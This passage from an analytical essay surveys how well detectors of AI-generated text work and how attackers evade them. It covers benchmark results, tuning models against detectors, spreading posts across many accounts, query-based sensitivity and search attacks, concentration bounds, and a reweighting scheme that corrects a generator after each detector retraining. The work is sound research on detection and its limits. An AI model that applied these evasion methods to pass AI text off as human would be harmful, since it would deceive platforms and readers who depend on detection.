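Muse-Glimmer's rewrites weren't especially human, since a detector trained on them caught 97.4%. The older detectors had learned differences that didn't carry over to these rewrites. Nakajima and Mizuno then tried to cover all 23 versions at once. Running 23 specialised detectors side by side caught nearly everything but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. One detector trained on a mixture flagged only 0.8% but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The best compromise, the 23 detectors with a joint cut-off, reduced false positives to about 0.8% but still missed one in six. These results are for single abstracts, and detection might work better on longer documents, but it is clearly less accurate when the operator doesn't know which model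 to look for.

### How large the gap is now

For ordinary output from popular chatbots, a single full-length text is usually enough. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in genres from novels to restaurant reviews, and on matching passages from four then-current models. Pangram, the most accurate, wrongly flagged less than 1% of human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of any model's passages. The other two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, wrongly flagged at most 2.4% and missed at most 7%. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on genre. These figures slightly overstate the accuracy of all four detectors, because the researchers chose the best cut-off for each genre using the same passages they tested on.

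Length mattered here too. GPTZero missed at most 5% of any model's Amazon reviews overall, but up to 13% of those under 50 words.

The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three products on 500-word passages. When AI models wrote from a plain request, the products together missed the AI text in three of 891 checks. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19. When the models had to imitate a particular author's style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of passages overall and about a quarter of the scientific ones.

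*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and newest of these comparisons, with 36,427 documents from 24 collections, averaging about 750 words. Pangram's latest version caught 97% of the fully AI-written documents and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model simply asked to judge the text, also caught 97% and flagged one human document. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram's maker, but the Gemini result makes it hard to attribute the finding to a test that favoured Pangram.

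Claims this strong need a large sample of human texts. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, also found no false positives for Pangram or GPTZero, but it tested only 200 human texts, too few to rule out a false positive rate of 1.5%. Finding no false positives in 9,687 human texts rules out rates much above 0.03%.

The results for Pangram show how much depends on the kind of AI text:

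| Test | AI text | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Four chat models, six genres | 0–0.75% | 0–2% |
| Epoch AI | Plain requests | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| Epoch AI | Imitation of an author | 0 of 495 | 10% |
| Desai and colleagues | Fully AI-written, 24 collections | 0 of 9,687 | 3% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Rewritten human abstracts | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5–79.8%, by model version |

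Nakajima and Mizuno tested the same version of Pangram as Epoch AI. It detected all the text that three models wrote from plain requests, but missed four in five of the abstracts that Muse-Glimmer rewrote.

A detector's advantage can't exceed TV, so Desai and colleagues' figures imply a TV of at least about 0.97 for the documents they tested. At that distance, detection doesn't require a batch of 600. The figures are strong evidence against the claim that human and AI writing have already converged, but much weaker evidence about short texts, rewritten human work, or a model trained to avoid detection.

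### Style that survives training against a detector

Rivera Soto and colleagues studied that last case. They tuned three small open models to write Reddit comments that the detector FastDetectGPT would rate as human, and its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.35. A second detector compared each comment's style with 100 examples from the original, untuned model. Its AUROC fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, and it stayed at 0.96 when the researchers tuned the models against the style detector itself. A control that used the same 100 examples but compared meaning instead of style reached only about 0.65, so having the examples doesn't explain the result.

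An AUROC of 0.35 means that the tuned comments usually scored as more human than the human comments did. An operator who knew about the tuning could reverse the rule and do better than chance.

The researchers then built a stronger attack that rewrites text in the style of particular people. They also averaged detectors' scores over several documents. Models tuned against FastDetectGPT became detectable with five comments. The stronger attack evaded detection for up to 50 comments on Reddit, but for fewer than five texts on blogs, which it hadn't trained on. The attack made δ smaller and larger batches made up for it, as the theorem predicts.

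The result somewhat overstates how well a defender would do. For each batch size, Rivera Soto and colleagues report the best of nine detectors, but a defender wouldn't know in advance which one to trust. The models were also small by current standards.

### What an attacker can do with feedback

An attacker with query access can try to make δ smaller. The number of posts needed for detection grows with 1/δ², so cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.02 raises it from 600 to 15,000, more than most accounts ever publish. But an attacker can lower a detector's score without lowering δ, as the tuned models show. In the dash example, an attacker who learned that dashes raise the score might remove them all, and an account with no dashes in 600 posts would be even easier to distinguish from a human one. Feedback on single posts shows the attacker which posts pass, but it gives only indirect evidence of how often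 people write each kind.

Spreading the output over many accounts is simpler. If all 600 posts come from one account, a detector with a 1% false positive rate catches that account more than 99% of the time. If ten posts come from each of 60 accounts, the best detector with the same false positive rate catches about 4% of the accounts, which is two or three of them. An attacker could do this without querying the detector, but queries can show how many posts an account can make before the detector flags it. The platform can respond by pooling posts from accounts that seem to belong together, but every real person it includes by mistake adds human text to the batch, so the detector needs more posts.

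## The view that any detector open to queries can be searched until it fails

A useful detector has to let some texts through, so an attacker who could submit every possible text would eventually find one that passes. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴⁰ different 200-token texts, and nearly all of them are gibberish. The view matters only if an attacker can find a useful text that passes within a feasible number of queries. Against a single detector that its operator never retrains, the number of queries needed can be as low as 20 or too large for any computer, depending mostly on how the verdict changes as the text changes.

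### Submitting rewrites until one passes

If verdicts on rewrites were independent, a detector that flags 95% of them would flag 14 rewrites in a row with probability 0.95¹⁴, or 0.49, and 45 in a row with probability 0.10. On average, the first rewrite to pass would be the 20th. More generally, if a detector misses a share ε of independent rewrites, the search takes about 1/ε queries.

In practice, a detector's verdicts on rewrites of the same essay are correlated, which slows the search. Suppose the detector flags every rewrite of nine essays in ten, and half the rewrites of the tenth. It flags 95% of rewrites overall, but after 14 queries per essay the attacker has got only about 10% of the essays through, compared with 51% if the verdicts were independent. Further queries hardly help. Variation of this kind always lowers the attacker's chances, because most of the repeated tries are wasted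 on the essays whose rewrites are most likely to be flagged.

The correlation matters less to an attacker who will accept any adequate essay on the French Revolution. The attacker can ask the model for a fresh draft each time and submit one rewrite of it. In this example, 5% of those rewrites pass, so the search again takes 20 queries on average.

If a detector misses one rewrite in a million, an adversary who keeps trying new rewrites needs about a million queries to evade it. The adversary can search faster by using the detector's verdicts to learn which changes matter.

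### Finding the direction of a flat boundary

Cox and Linnartz described such a search for image watermark detectors, called the "sensitivity attack", in 1997, and Kalker, Linnartz and van Dijk analysed it in 1998. It applies to detectors that multiply each pixel's brightness by a secret weight, add the results, and flag the image if the total reaches a cut-off. In a space with one dimension per pixel, the images whose total equals the cut-off form a flat surface. The weights give the direction perpendicular to that surface, in which the total changes fastest.

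An attacker can find this direction from yes-or-no answers alone, then use it to remove the mark with the smallest possible change. The attacker first degrades the marked image until the detector only just flags it, then adjusts one pixel at a time to see how much its value must change before the verdict flips.

For example, a detector might score a three-pixel image as 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃, with a cut-off of 10. An image with the values 5.5, 2 and 2 scores 11. The verdict flips when the first pixel falls by just over 0.5, the second rises by just over 1, or the third falls by just over 1. The attacker can conclude from these changes that the first pixel has twice the weight of the others and that the second has the opposite sign, without knowing the score, the cut-off or the distance between them.

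For each pixel, the attacker needs one or two queries to find the sign of its weight and about ten more to measure its size accurately by repeatedly halving the range, so the total grows roughly in proportion to N. A 512-by-512 greyscale image requires at least 262,000 queries, which an operator who limits or logs queries might well notice. A watermark that uses only a few thousand components of the image requires far fewer.

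In 10,000 dimensions, a typical random change moves the detector's score only about a hundredth as far as an equally large change in the most effective direction. An attacker who first finds that direction can then make the entire allowed edit along it.

The method doesn't need the boundary to be flat everywhere. A smooth curved boundary looks flat from close up, so the attacker can find the local direction, move, and measure again. Text is more awkward, because nobody can change a word by a hundredth. Still, a text at the cut-off gives away something similar. In the green-red watermark with γ = 0.25, a text of 200 tokens needs 75 green ones to reach a z-score of 4. If it has exactly 75, replacing a green token with one that isn't green flips the verdict, so a single query can reveal a token's colour. (The replacement can also change the colours of the next few tokens, which makes the answer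 less reliable.)

Choi, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, argue that an attacker can search any yes-or-no detector until it fails. They study watermarks in computer code, which are encoded in choices such as variable names or whether to write "a < b" or "b > a". An attacker can alter these choices one at a time and query the detector after each change until it no longer detects the watermark. The number of queries needed is proportional to N, the number of places to alter in the file, which they put at 10 to 30 for typical files.

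The number of queries needed depends on how the detector works as well as on N. A file with 20 two-way choices has about a million versions. If the detector missed only one of them and gave no hint of which, the search would take half a million queries on average. It takes about 20 queries when each altered choice removes a little of the evidence, as in detectors that add up many small signs or take a vote among them. Watermarks usually work this way because they have to survive accidental edits.

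### Learning enough to evade

The sensitivity attack recovers nearly the whole detector, which is more than an attacker needs. Lowd and Meek made this point about spam filters in 2005. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and each change to the blocked message adds a penalty. The attacker wants a passing message whose total penalty is close to the lowest possible. Lowd and Meek asked which filters always let an attacker find such a message with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

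Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker facing a linear filter with continuous features can find a passing message whose total change is as close to the minimum as they like. Filters that only check which words are present are harder to search, because the attacker can't make arbitrarily small changes. They also showed that if every change counts equally, the attacker can still find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

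Their method starts from the passing message and lists its differences from the blocked one. The attacker drops any difference the message doesn't need to pass, then looks for two differences that a single other change could replace. If the list is more than twice as long as necessary, such a swap always exists, because the two weakest changes on it have less combined effect than the strongest change on the shortest list. The attacker never has to work out the filter's weights.

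This result is worrying for a detector whose score adds up separate features of a text. It doesn't directly cover a neural network, where the effect of one word can depend on all the others. It also counts the damage from each change separately, but two edits to a paragraph that are harmless on their own can contradict each other.

### Two public tests

The best-known historical case is a challenge held in 2000 by the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), an industry group. SDMI invited the public to remove watermarks from music and offered a service that let them check whether they had succeeded. Deng, Nakra and Wu (2026), in *Position*, a paper on watermarks for 3D scenes, describe the service as an imitation of the detector inside a digital music player. The challengers had no description of the watermarking methods and no unmarked copy of the recording they were trying to clean. Even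 so, a team that included Wu reported in 2001 that it had defeated the watermarks.

Deng and colleagues conclude that access to a detector is often enough to evade it, even when the detector is complex. The challenge only partly supports this. Participants could also study the marked recordings, so their success doesn't show how much the detector's answers helped.

A later contest, Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS), provides more direct evidence about the sensitivity attack. Contestants tried to erase a watermark while keeping image quality as high as possible. Westfeld, a computer scientist in Dresden, reports that a specialised sensitivity attack was one of the more successful approaches. Another was to reduce the small visual flaws the watermark had introduced, which depends more on studying the image than on querying the detector.

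### Why a miss may be close to almost every text

These searches exploit detectors whose decision boundaries have a convenient shape. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) argue that in many high-dimensional settings, no shape would protect a classifier that makes errors at all often, because almost every input is close to an error. This follows from "concentration of measure", a property of many high-dimensional spaces in which any set with a reasonable share of the probability lies near almost every point.

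Tossing 1,000 fair coins shows the effect. Only about 1% of sequences have 463 heads or fewer. But a typical sequence has about 500 heads, so turning over 37 coins is enough to bring it into that set. About 99% of sequences have at most 537 heads and can be brought into the set by turning over 74 coins or fewer, which is less than 8% of the total.

For a detector, the rare set consists of the AI texts it misses. Suppose a text has n positions, each filled independently of the others, and the detector misses a share ε of texts. Then all but a share δ of texts are within

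√(n ln(1/ε)/2) + √(n ln(1/δ)/2)

changes of a miss, whatever the detector's rule.

To prove this, let f(x) be the number of changes that text x needs to reach the nearest miss, and let a be the average of f. Changing one position of x changes f by at most 1, so if the positions are independent, McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability that f is at least b below its average by e^(−2b²/n). Missed texts have f = 0, so setting b = a gives ε ≤ e^(−2a²/n). Solving for a shows that the average distance is at most the first term. The same inequality bounds the probability of values above the average, so at most a share δ of texts need more changes than the two terms combined.

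If n = 1,000 and both shares are 1%, each term is about 48, so 99% of texts are within 96 changes of a miss. The table shows how this varies.

| Positions | Share of texts missed | Changes that suffice for 99% of texts | As a share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 30 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 96 | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | One in a million | 131 | 13% |
| 1,000 | One in a trillion | 166 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 303 | 3% |

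Improving the detector helps surprisingly little. If its miss rate falls from 1% to one in a million, retrying takes 10,000 times as long, but the nearest text it misses is only 35 changes further away.

The last row seems to contradict the previous section, where longer texts helped the detector, because it assumes that the miss rate stays at 1% as the text gets longer. If a detector makes full use of a longer text, its miss rate falls exponentially with length, and the attacker has to change a constant share of the text. In the example of dashes in 600 posts, the detector misses about 0.7% of the model's accounts, so by the first term of the formula, the average distance to a miss is at most 39 posts. The true average is 30, the difference between the model's usual 360 posts with a dash and the cut-off of 330. With 6,000 posts and a cut-off of 3,300, the attacker has to change about 300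 posts, which is 5% in both cases.

### Searching for the nearby miss

The theorem shows that a nearby miss exists but not where it is, and random changes almost never produce one. In a sequence with 537 heads, flipping 74 coins chosen at random lowers the number of heads by only five or six on average, because many of the flips turn tails into heads. The chance that all 74 coins are heads is less than one in 10²⁰.

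Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, proved that an attacker can efficiently find a nearby text that the detector misses. The attacker goes through the text from the first position to the last. At each position, they estimate the chance that the detector would miss the text if everything up to that point stayed fixed and the rest were drawn at random. They do this by drawing many random endings and submitting the resulting texts to the detector. If a different value at this position would multiply the chance by at least e^λ, or the existing value would divide it by at least that much, the attacker switches to the best value. Otherwise, they leave the position unchanged.

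The chance starts at ε, and it has to end at 1, because by then the text is complete and the detector misses it. Its logarithm therefore rises by ln(1/ε) in total. Every switch adds at least λ, while the other positions subtract at most λ²/2 each on average. This gives

λ × (expected number of changes) − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε).

With the best choice of λ, the expected number of changes is at most √(2n ln(1/ε)), which for n = 1,000 and ε = 1% is again 96. This calculation assumes the attacker knows each chance exactly. Etesami and colleagues show that the attacker can use estimates instead, which increases the number of changes by a constant factor. The number of queries grows polynomially with n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

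Polynomial growth can still mean many queries. Estimating a 1% chance of a miss to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 queries, and the attacker needs at least one estimate for each of 1,000 positions. Each estimate takes fewer queries as the chance rises, but the total is still in the millions. An attacker who would accept any text could instead submit fresh ones and expect the detector to miss one after about 100. The longer search is worthwhile only for someone who wants to keep roughly 90% of a particular text.

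The method needs both adaptive queries and queries about texts that the attacker would never use. Etesami and colleagues prove this for random binary strings and a detector that misses half of them. If the attacker has to choose all the queries in advance and keep them close to the original string, no list of polynomial length reliably works for the strings that the detector catches. This is a worst-case result, in which the detector's boundary lies in a direction that the attacker doesn't know.

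Adapting to the detector's answers doesn't help an attacker who stays within the edit budget. The detector flags every string until the first success, so the earlier answers carry no information and the attacker could have written the whole list beforehand. The sensitivity attack avoids this problem by starting from an image so degraded that the detector only just flags it, even though the image itself is useless. Attackers who can see the detector's scores don't have this problem, because flagged texts close to the original still get different scores.

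### Real text isn't a row of coins

The concentration theorem assumes that the word at each position in a text is independent of the others, but words in real text depend on one another. Suppose half of a model's texts are in English and half in Spanish, and a detector misses all the Spanish ones. Because it misses 50% of texts, the formula would put 99% of 1,000-word English texts within about 70 word changes of a text the detector misses. But changing 70 words doesn't turn an English essay into a Spanish one. When texts form separate clusters like this, a detector can miss every text in one cluster without making the others any easier to attack.

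One could still apply the theorem by treating a text as 1,000 words drawn independently. Then ε is the share of random word strings that the detector misses, which is weak evidence of how well it performs on essays, and the nearby text it misses is another word string that may be nonsense. Even if the rest of an essay is unchanged, 96 badly chosen words can easily ruin it, and the theorem doesn't require the changes to preserve grammar or meaning.

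Etesami and colleagues also prove a version for sequences in which each item depends on the earlier ones, as in text written by a language model. The attacker overrides some of the choices during generation, and the process continues from the altered text. The limit on the number of overrides has the same form as before, but "nearby" has a different meaning because a single override can change every word. For example, if the attacker replaces the first word with a Spanish one, the model may write the rest in Spanish. The theorem shows that a small number of overrides leads to some text that passes, which is useful to a spammer but much less useful to someone who wants a finished essay to pass.

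Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether real images form a concentrated space. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) notes that results based on concentration don't yet cover natural data such as images or voices, whose distributions nobody understands precisely. It examines whether cryptographic hardness could protect a classifier even when nearby errors exist.

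The theory may fit AI images better than photographs. Fawzi and colleagues, cited by Mahloujifar and colleagues, showed that vulnerability can carry over from a concentrated space to the images that a smooth model generates from it. For photographs, the existence of such a model is an assumption, but many AI image generators do start from random Gaussian noise, which is concentrated. The argument still needs the generator to be smooth enough that a small change in the noise makes only a small change in the picture.

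### What one bit per answer can guarantee

A misclassified input close to the original is no use to an attacker who can't make enough queries to find it. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) studied how many queries a classifier is guaranteed to withstand. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training method. The only things the attacker doesn't know are the training data and any random choices made in training.

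After at most q yes-or-no queries, the attacker has to commit to a perturbation rule, which assigns a slightly altered version to every possible input. The rule succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier could cause. The attacker may fail with probability κ, taken over the random training of the classifier. Let P be the largest probability with which any single rule, fixed in advance, succeeds against a classifier trained in this way. Then

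q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/P).

The attacker's queries form a decision tree. Each query has two possible answers, so q queries can produce at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Each rule succeeds with probability at most P, so the attacker's chance of success is at most 2^q × P. This bound must be at least 1 − κ, and taking logarithms gives the theorem.

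Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely classifiers and each rule works against only one of them, so P is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the attacker may fail 1% of the time, the bound is 99.99, so they need at least 100 queries. A computer trying a billion rules per second would take about 40 trillion years to try them all, but the theorem guarantees only that the attacker needs at least 100 queries, which they could make in minutes.

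The guarantee grows slowly because each answer can rule out half of the remaining possibilities. Doubling the number of possible classifiers adds only one query, and squaring it doubles the guarantee. To guarantee a million queries by this argument, the operator would need a secret of about a million bits. If the detector returns a score with 1,024 distinguishable values, each answer can carry ten bits, so by the same reasoning the guarantee falls from 100 queries to 10.

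High accuracy doesn't raise the guarantee much either. Głuch and Urbanke prove that, under certain conditions, a classifier with an error rate of 2⁻ᵏ withstands a number of queries proportional to k. The main condition is that the trained classifier is not much more likely to misclassify any one input near the data than an average input. In a favourable case, where the error rate is one in a million and the best possible attack succeeds on half of all inputs, their formula guarantees that the classifier withstands 18 queries.

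### Detectors with many separate secrets

Some classifiers resist this kind of search better because their boundaries contain a lot of independent detail. Głuch and Urbanke study the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. In their test problem, the two classes lie on parallel lines, and the attacker may move each point by a tenth of the distance between the lines. They prove that a near-optimal attack requires a number of queries at least proportional to m, the number of training examples. The boundary near one example depends only on its neighbours, so an attacker who queries one place learns nothing about the boundary far away.

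A straight-line classifier on the same problem is much easier to attack. The attacker can find two points on the line by repeated halving, and these determine the whole line, so the number of queries doesn't grow with m. Two detectors can therefore look equally accurate in ordinary tests but differ greatly in how many queries they withstand.

Their second example is a neural network with quadratic units, trained to tell apart two spheres of different sizes in d dimensions. Its boundary is a sphere stretched in directions the attacker doesn't know. Głuch and Urbanke prove that the attack needs a number of queries proportional to d, but only for a simplified model in which all the errors lie in one randomly placed cap of a sphere. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. They also expect about d² queries to be enough, since roughly that many numbers describe the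 boundary. For d = 500, the estimates are 500 and 250,000 queries, ignoring constant factors.

The operator can also add randomness. Głuch and Urbanke give a method that works with any accurate classifier and at most doubles its error rate. The number of queries it withstands is proportional to the distance between the classes divided by the product of √d and the size of the allowed change, where d is the number of dimensions. The method is more a proof of principle than a practical defence, because in 10,000 dimensions a guarantee of 100 queries would cover only changes about 10,000 times smaller than the distance between the classes, again ignoring constants.

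These results concern an attacker who wants a rule that works across many inputs, such as a company selling a tool that makes AI text pass as human. Against a nearest-neighbour classifier, the company has to explore the whole boundary, but a student with one essay only has to explore the part near that essay. More training examples add detail elsewhere on the boundary, which doesn't make the student's search harder. Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that the number of queries needed for a single input is a separate question.

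Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, set a stricter standard, under which the attacker must find an error near an input whenever one exists. They show that for some simple kinds of classifier, no finite number of queries can establish how vulnerable the classifier is. An operator who tests a detector only by querying it may therefore never be able to rule out that a slightly altered AI-generated text would escape detection. They also show that for certain classes of classifier, if an attacker can meet the strict standard with few queries, a developer can train a robust classifier from a modest number of examples. Roughly, the training has to take into account only the altered inputs that the attacker would query.

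### When the answers reveal almost nothing

The theorem of Głuch and Urbanke gives a minimum number of queries, and the true number can be far higher. For a 100-bit secret number, the minimum is 100. An attacker can finish in 100 queries if each answer reveals whether the secret is above a chosen value, because each query can halve the remaining range. If each answer reveals only whether a guess is exactly right, as with a password, the attacker needs about 2⁹⁹ guesses on average.

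A detector can't behave entirely like a password check, because it has to flag lightly edited AI texts and pass human ones. Its verdict must change somewhere between the two, and an attacker can search for that point. But finding it doesn't necessarily reveal which edits would work on another text. Counting the bits an attacker receives also leaves out the computation needed to interpret them. A hundred verdicts may contain enough information to identify a secret key even if there is no practical way to compute the key from them. Cryptographic defences rely on this possibility.

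## The view that retraining the detector only delays its defeat

When AI texts get past a detector, its operators can add them to the training data and deploy a better version, but attackers will then adjust to it. A short argument from complexity theory suggests that the attacker eventually wins this contest. If the attacker corrects the generator in the right way after each defeat, even the best detectors can beat the generator only a limited number of times.

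### The contest as a game

In each round, the defender trains on human text and the latest AI text, and deploys the best detector it can find in some class, such as all neural networks of a given size. The attacker then queries that detector and adjusts the generator (the model or procedure that produces the AI text) before the defender retrains.

AI developers have used the same game as a training method. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network generates samples and another learns to tell them from real ones. Tewari explains that with unlimited capacity, the game would end with the generator matching the real distribution and the other network only able to guess. Actual networks have limited capacity, and training them in turns can be unstable. The generator may also settle on a narrow range of outputs, which would be easier for a retrained detector to catch. Playing many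 rounds therefore doesn't by itself guarantee that the attacker will win. The attacker also needs a rule for adjusting the generator that makes progress every round.

### A correction that always makes progress

Suppose detector D gives each text a value between 0 and 1, and on average gives the generator's texts a value ε higher than human ones. For yes-or-no verdicts, ε is the detector's advantage. The attacker replaces the generator's distribution p with

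q(x) = p(x)e^(−4εD(x)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Texts that the detector finds suspicious become rarer and the others become more common.

This brings the generator closer to the human distribution H, as measured by the KL divergence from the section on convergence. Writing E_H and E_p for averages over human and generated texts,

KL(H‖p) − KL(H‖q) = E_H[ln(q/p)] = −4ε E_H[D] − ln Z.

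Z is the average of e^(−4εD) over the generator's texts. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound for quantities between 0 and 1, gives

ln Z ≤ −4ε E_p[D] + 2ε².

The reduction in KL is therefore at least 4ε(E_p[D] − E_H[D]) − 2ε². The difference in brackets is ε, so the reduction is at least 4ε² − 2ε² = 2ε².

KL can never fall below zero. If it starts at KL(H‖p₀), there can be at most

KL(H‖p₀) / (2ε²)

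rounds in which the defender has an advantage of ε or more. The table shows what this means for a starting KL of 50 nats, which is 0.1 nats per token over 500 tokens.

| Advantage | AI text caught at a 1% false positive rate | KL lost per round | Most rounds possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 91% | 1.62 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.02 | 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 0.0002 | 250,000 |

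In the earlier example, a model puts a dash in 60% of its posts and people put one in 50% of theirs, so a detector that flags dashes has an advantage of 0.1. To apply the correction, the attacker multiplies the probability of every post with a dash by e^(−0.4), or 0.67. After renormalising, 50.1% of the model's posts have a dash. KL falls from 0.0204 to almost nothing, so one round is enough. If the attacker removed every dash instead, the next detector could have an advantage of 0.5.

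The attacker needs to know the advantage to choose the size of the correction, and can estimate it from the detector's verdicts alone. Submitting 5,000 human texts and 5,000 generated ones gives the difference in flag rates with a standard error of at most one percentage point.

The bound also depends on how much text the detector judges at once. KL adds up over independent texts, so if one post contributes 50 nats, a batch of 600 posts from the same account contributes 30,000. The defender could then have an advantage of 0.1 in as many as 1.5 million rounds, so pooling posts can make the contest much longer.

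### Where the argument comes from

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009) used this technique in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* to imitate complicated mathematical functions. They start with a crude imitation, look for a test that distinguishes it from the original, and use the test to correct it. They track squared error instead of KL, and show that after at most 1/ε² corrections, every test in the class has an advantage of ε or less.

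Vadhan and Zheng (2013), in *A Uniform Min-Max Theorem with Applications in Cryptography*, recast the process as a two-player game and measured progress by KL. Their first player starts from the uniform distribution, which for text means choosing every token at random. The number of rounds is finite even from that start. For texts of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the starting KL is at most 2,164 nats, so the formula above allows at most about 108,000 rounds with an advantage of 0.1.

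Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, apply the reweighting step to language models. They use a smaller correction, with ε in the exponent instead of 4ε, and prove a reduction of ε²/2, a quarter of the one above. To explain why GANs had done well with images and poorly with text, they argue that using a detector to improve a language model is a roundabout way of making human text more probable under the model, which ordinary training does directly.

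### Fooling detectors of limited power

When no detector in the defender's class has an advantage above ε, the generator is "ε-indistinguishable" from people to that class. This condition is much weaker than a small total variation distance, because the two distributions may hardly overlap even when no detector in the class can tell them apart.

A crude generator shows how weak it is. Suppose the attacker collects 35 million human texts at random and always outputs one of them. By a standard sampling bound, such a list can leave every detector that fits in a million bits with an advantage of at most 0.1. The total variation distance is still close to 1, since a defender with enough memory to store the list would catch the generator every time and hardly ever flag a person. (Trevisan and colleagues credit the observation that real samples can fool a limited class to Elad Verbin.)

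The defender can win again by moving to a larger class of detectors. This doesn't increase the maximum number of rounds, because the proof uses only each detector's advantage, not its size. But it makes the attacker's task harder, because every correction builds another detector into the generator, so larger detectors require a larger generator. Trevisan and colleagues prove that this growth is sometimes unavoidable. For any size limit, some functions have no imitation within the limit that fools moderately larger tests.

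Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, found a way around this obstacle. The earlier result fixes a size limit, then picks a function that is hard to imitate at that size. If the function is fixed first, there is always some size at which an imitation fools tests far larger than itself. An earlier version, *Supersimulators*, shows that an imitation of size s can keep tests of size s¹⁰⁰ from telling it apart from the function with an advantage above 0.1, but for inputs of n bits, s may be as large as n raised to the power 10³⁰⁰. The result concerns yes-or-no functions of random inputs, not essays. It is evidence that a defender can't count on always winning by using a bigger detector, but it doesn't give an attacker a practical way to build an imitation.

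### Getting there by ordinary training

The attacker may not need to adapt to each retrained detector. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that training a model to predict the next token can make its output indistinguishable from the text it was trained on for a whole class of detectors, even if the developer knows none of them.

Each detector sees the beginning of a human document and the next k tokens, which come from either the document or the model. Detectors and models are both recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time while updating an internal memory. The theorem covers detectors within set limits on size and running time. With probability at least 0.9, a developer who trains models of only two sizes will get one against which no such detector has an average advantage above ε. The size of that model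 grows polynomially with k, 1/ε and the detector's size, and doesn't depend on the length of the document.

The proof shows that if some detector had an advantage of ε, a slightly larger model could include the reweighting and lower its average loss per token by at least ε²/4k. If the best model of the next size up doesn't improve by that much, no such detector exists. Improvements that large can't happen often, because a model that guesses at random has a loss of only the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With k = 10, ε = 0.1 and 50,000 tokens, at most about 43,000 sizes can be followed by such an improvement. The developer picks a size at random from a range ten times as long, so at least 90% of the time no such detector exists for the chosen model.

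This result supports the pessimistic view more strongly than the fall in KL discussed earlier, because it holds even when Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound on total variation. But it assumes that the developer finds the model with the lowest possible loss on the true distribution, whereas actual training uses a finite sample and may stop well short of the minimum. Cao and Vempala leave open how much data would be enough. The theorem also doesn't cover transformers, which most current language models are, or the post-training that makes chatbots recognisable. It would apply to a 700-token essay written from scratch only if k were at least 700.

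The guaranteed running time is also exponential, at around 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ steps for k = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. Cao and Vempala think some slowdown of this kind is unavoidable for certain texts, such as a number followed by its prime factors. A person can write such a text by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that writes from left to right has to factor the number, which may be infeasible, while a detector only has to multiply the factors to check them. People who write puzzles and exam questions also often work backwards from the answer, but their problems are seldom as hard as factoring.

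### The price of a corrected text

The bound on rounds leaves out the work of producing each text. The most direct way to sample from the reweighted distribution is to write drafts with the original generator and discard the suspicious ones at the right rate. If a share Z of drafts survives, no text can become more than 1/Z times as probable as before, so KL can fall by at most ln(1/Z). Lowering KL by Δ nats with this method takes at least e^Δ drafts per text kept, which is 148 drafts for 5 nats, about 22,000 for 10, and 5 × 10²¹ for all 50.

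Discarding drafts also requires every detector from the earlier rounds, because the weights depend on all of them. After ten rounds, nine of the ten detectors can probably no longer be queried. The attacker needs a copy of each one or has to retrain the generator to incorporate each correction. Retraining avoids discarding drafts, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will produce the reweighted distribution.

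Alvarez-Melis and colleagues avoid the exponential computation by correcting one token at a time. The probabilities then have to add up to 1 only over the vocabulary, not over all possible texts, and the procedure takes polynomial time. It needs a detector that can score a single next token after a human-written opening, and one that scores only finished essays can't do this directly. Even with a suitable detector, a 200-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000 would require 10 million evaluations in each round, which is practical only for someone who has a copy of the detector.

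A defender can make copying difficult by using a secret key. The formula uses the detector's value for every text, but the attacker sees values only for the texts submitted and has to predict the rest. If the verdicts depend on the key, predicting them may be infeasible, and the attacker has to submit drafts until one passes. Suppose a watermark detector misses one draft in a million and almost never flags human text. Four corrections would raise the share of unflagged texts above 80%, so the defender loses within a few rounds, but producing each of those texts would still take about 800,000 drafts.

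Reweighting also can't produce text that the generator never writes. Tewari notes that language models commonly choose only among the most likely next tokens. Any human text containing even one unlikely word then has zero probability under the generator, so the KL divergence is infinite and there is no longer a limit on the number of rounds.

### When matching people isn't enough

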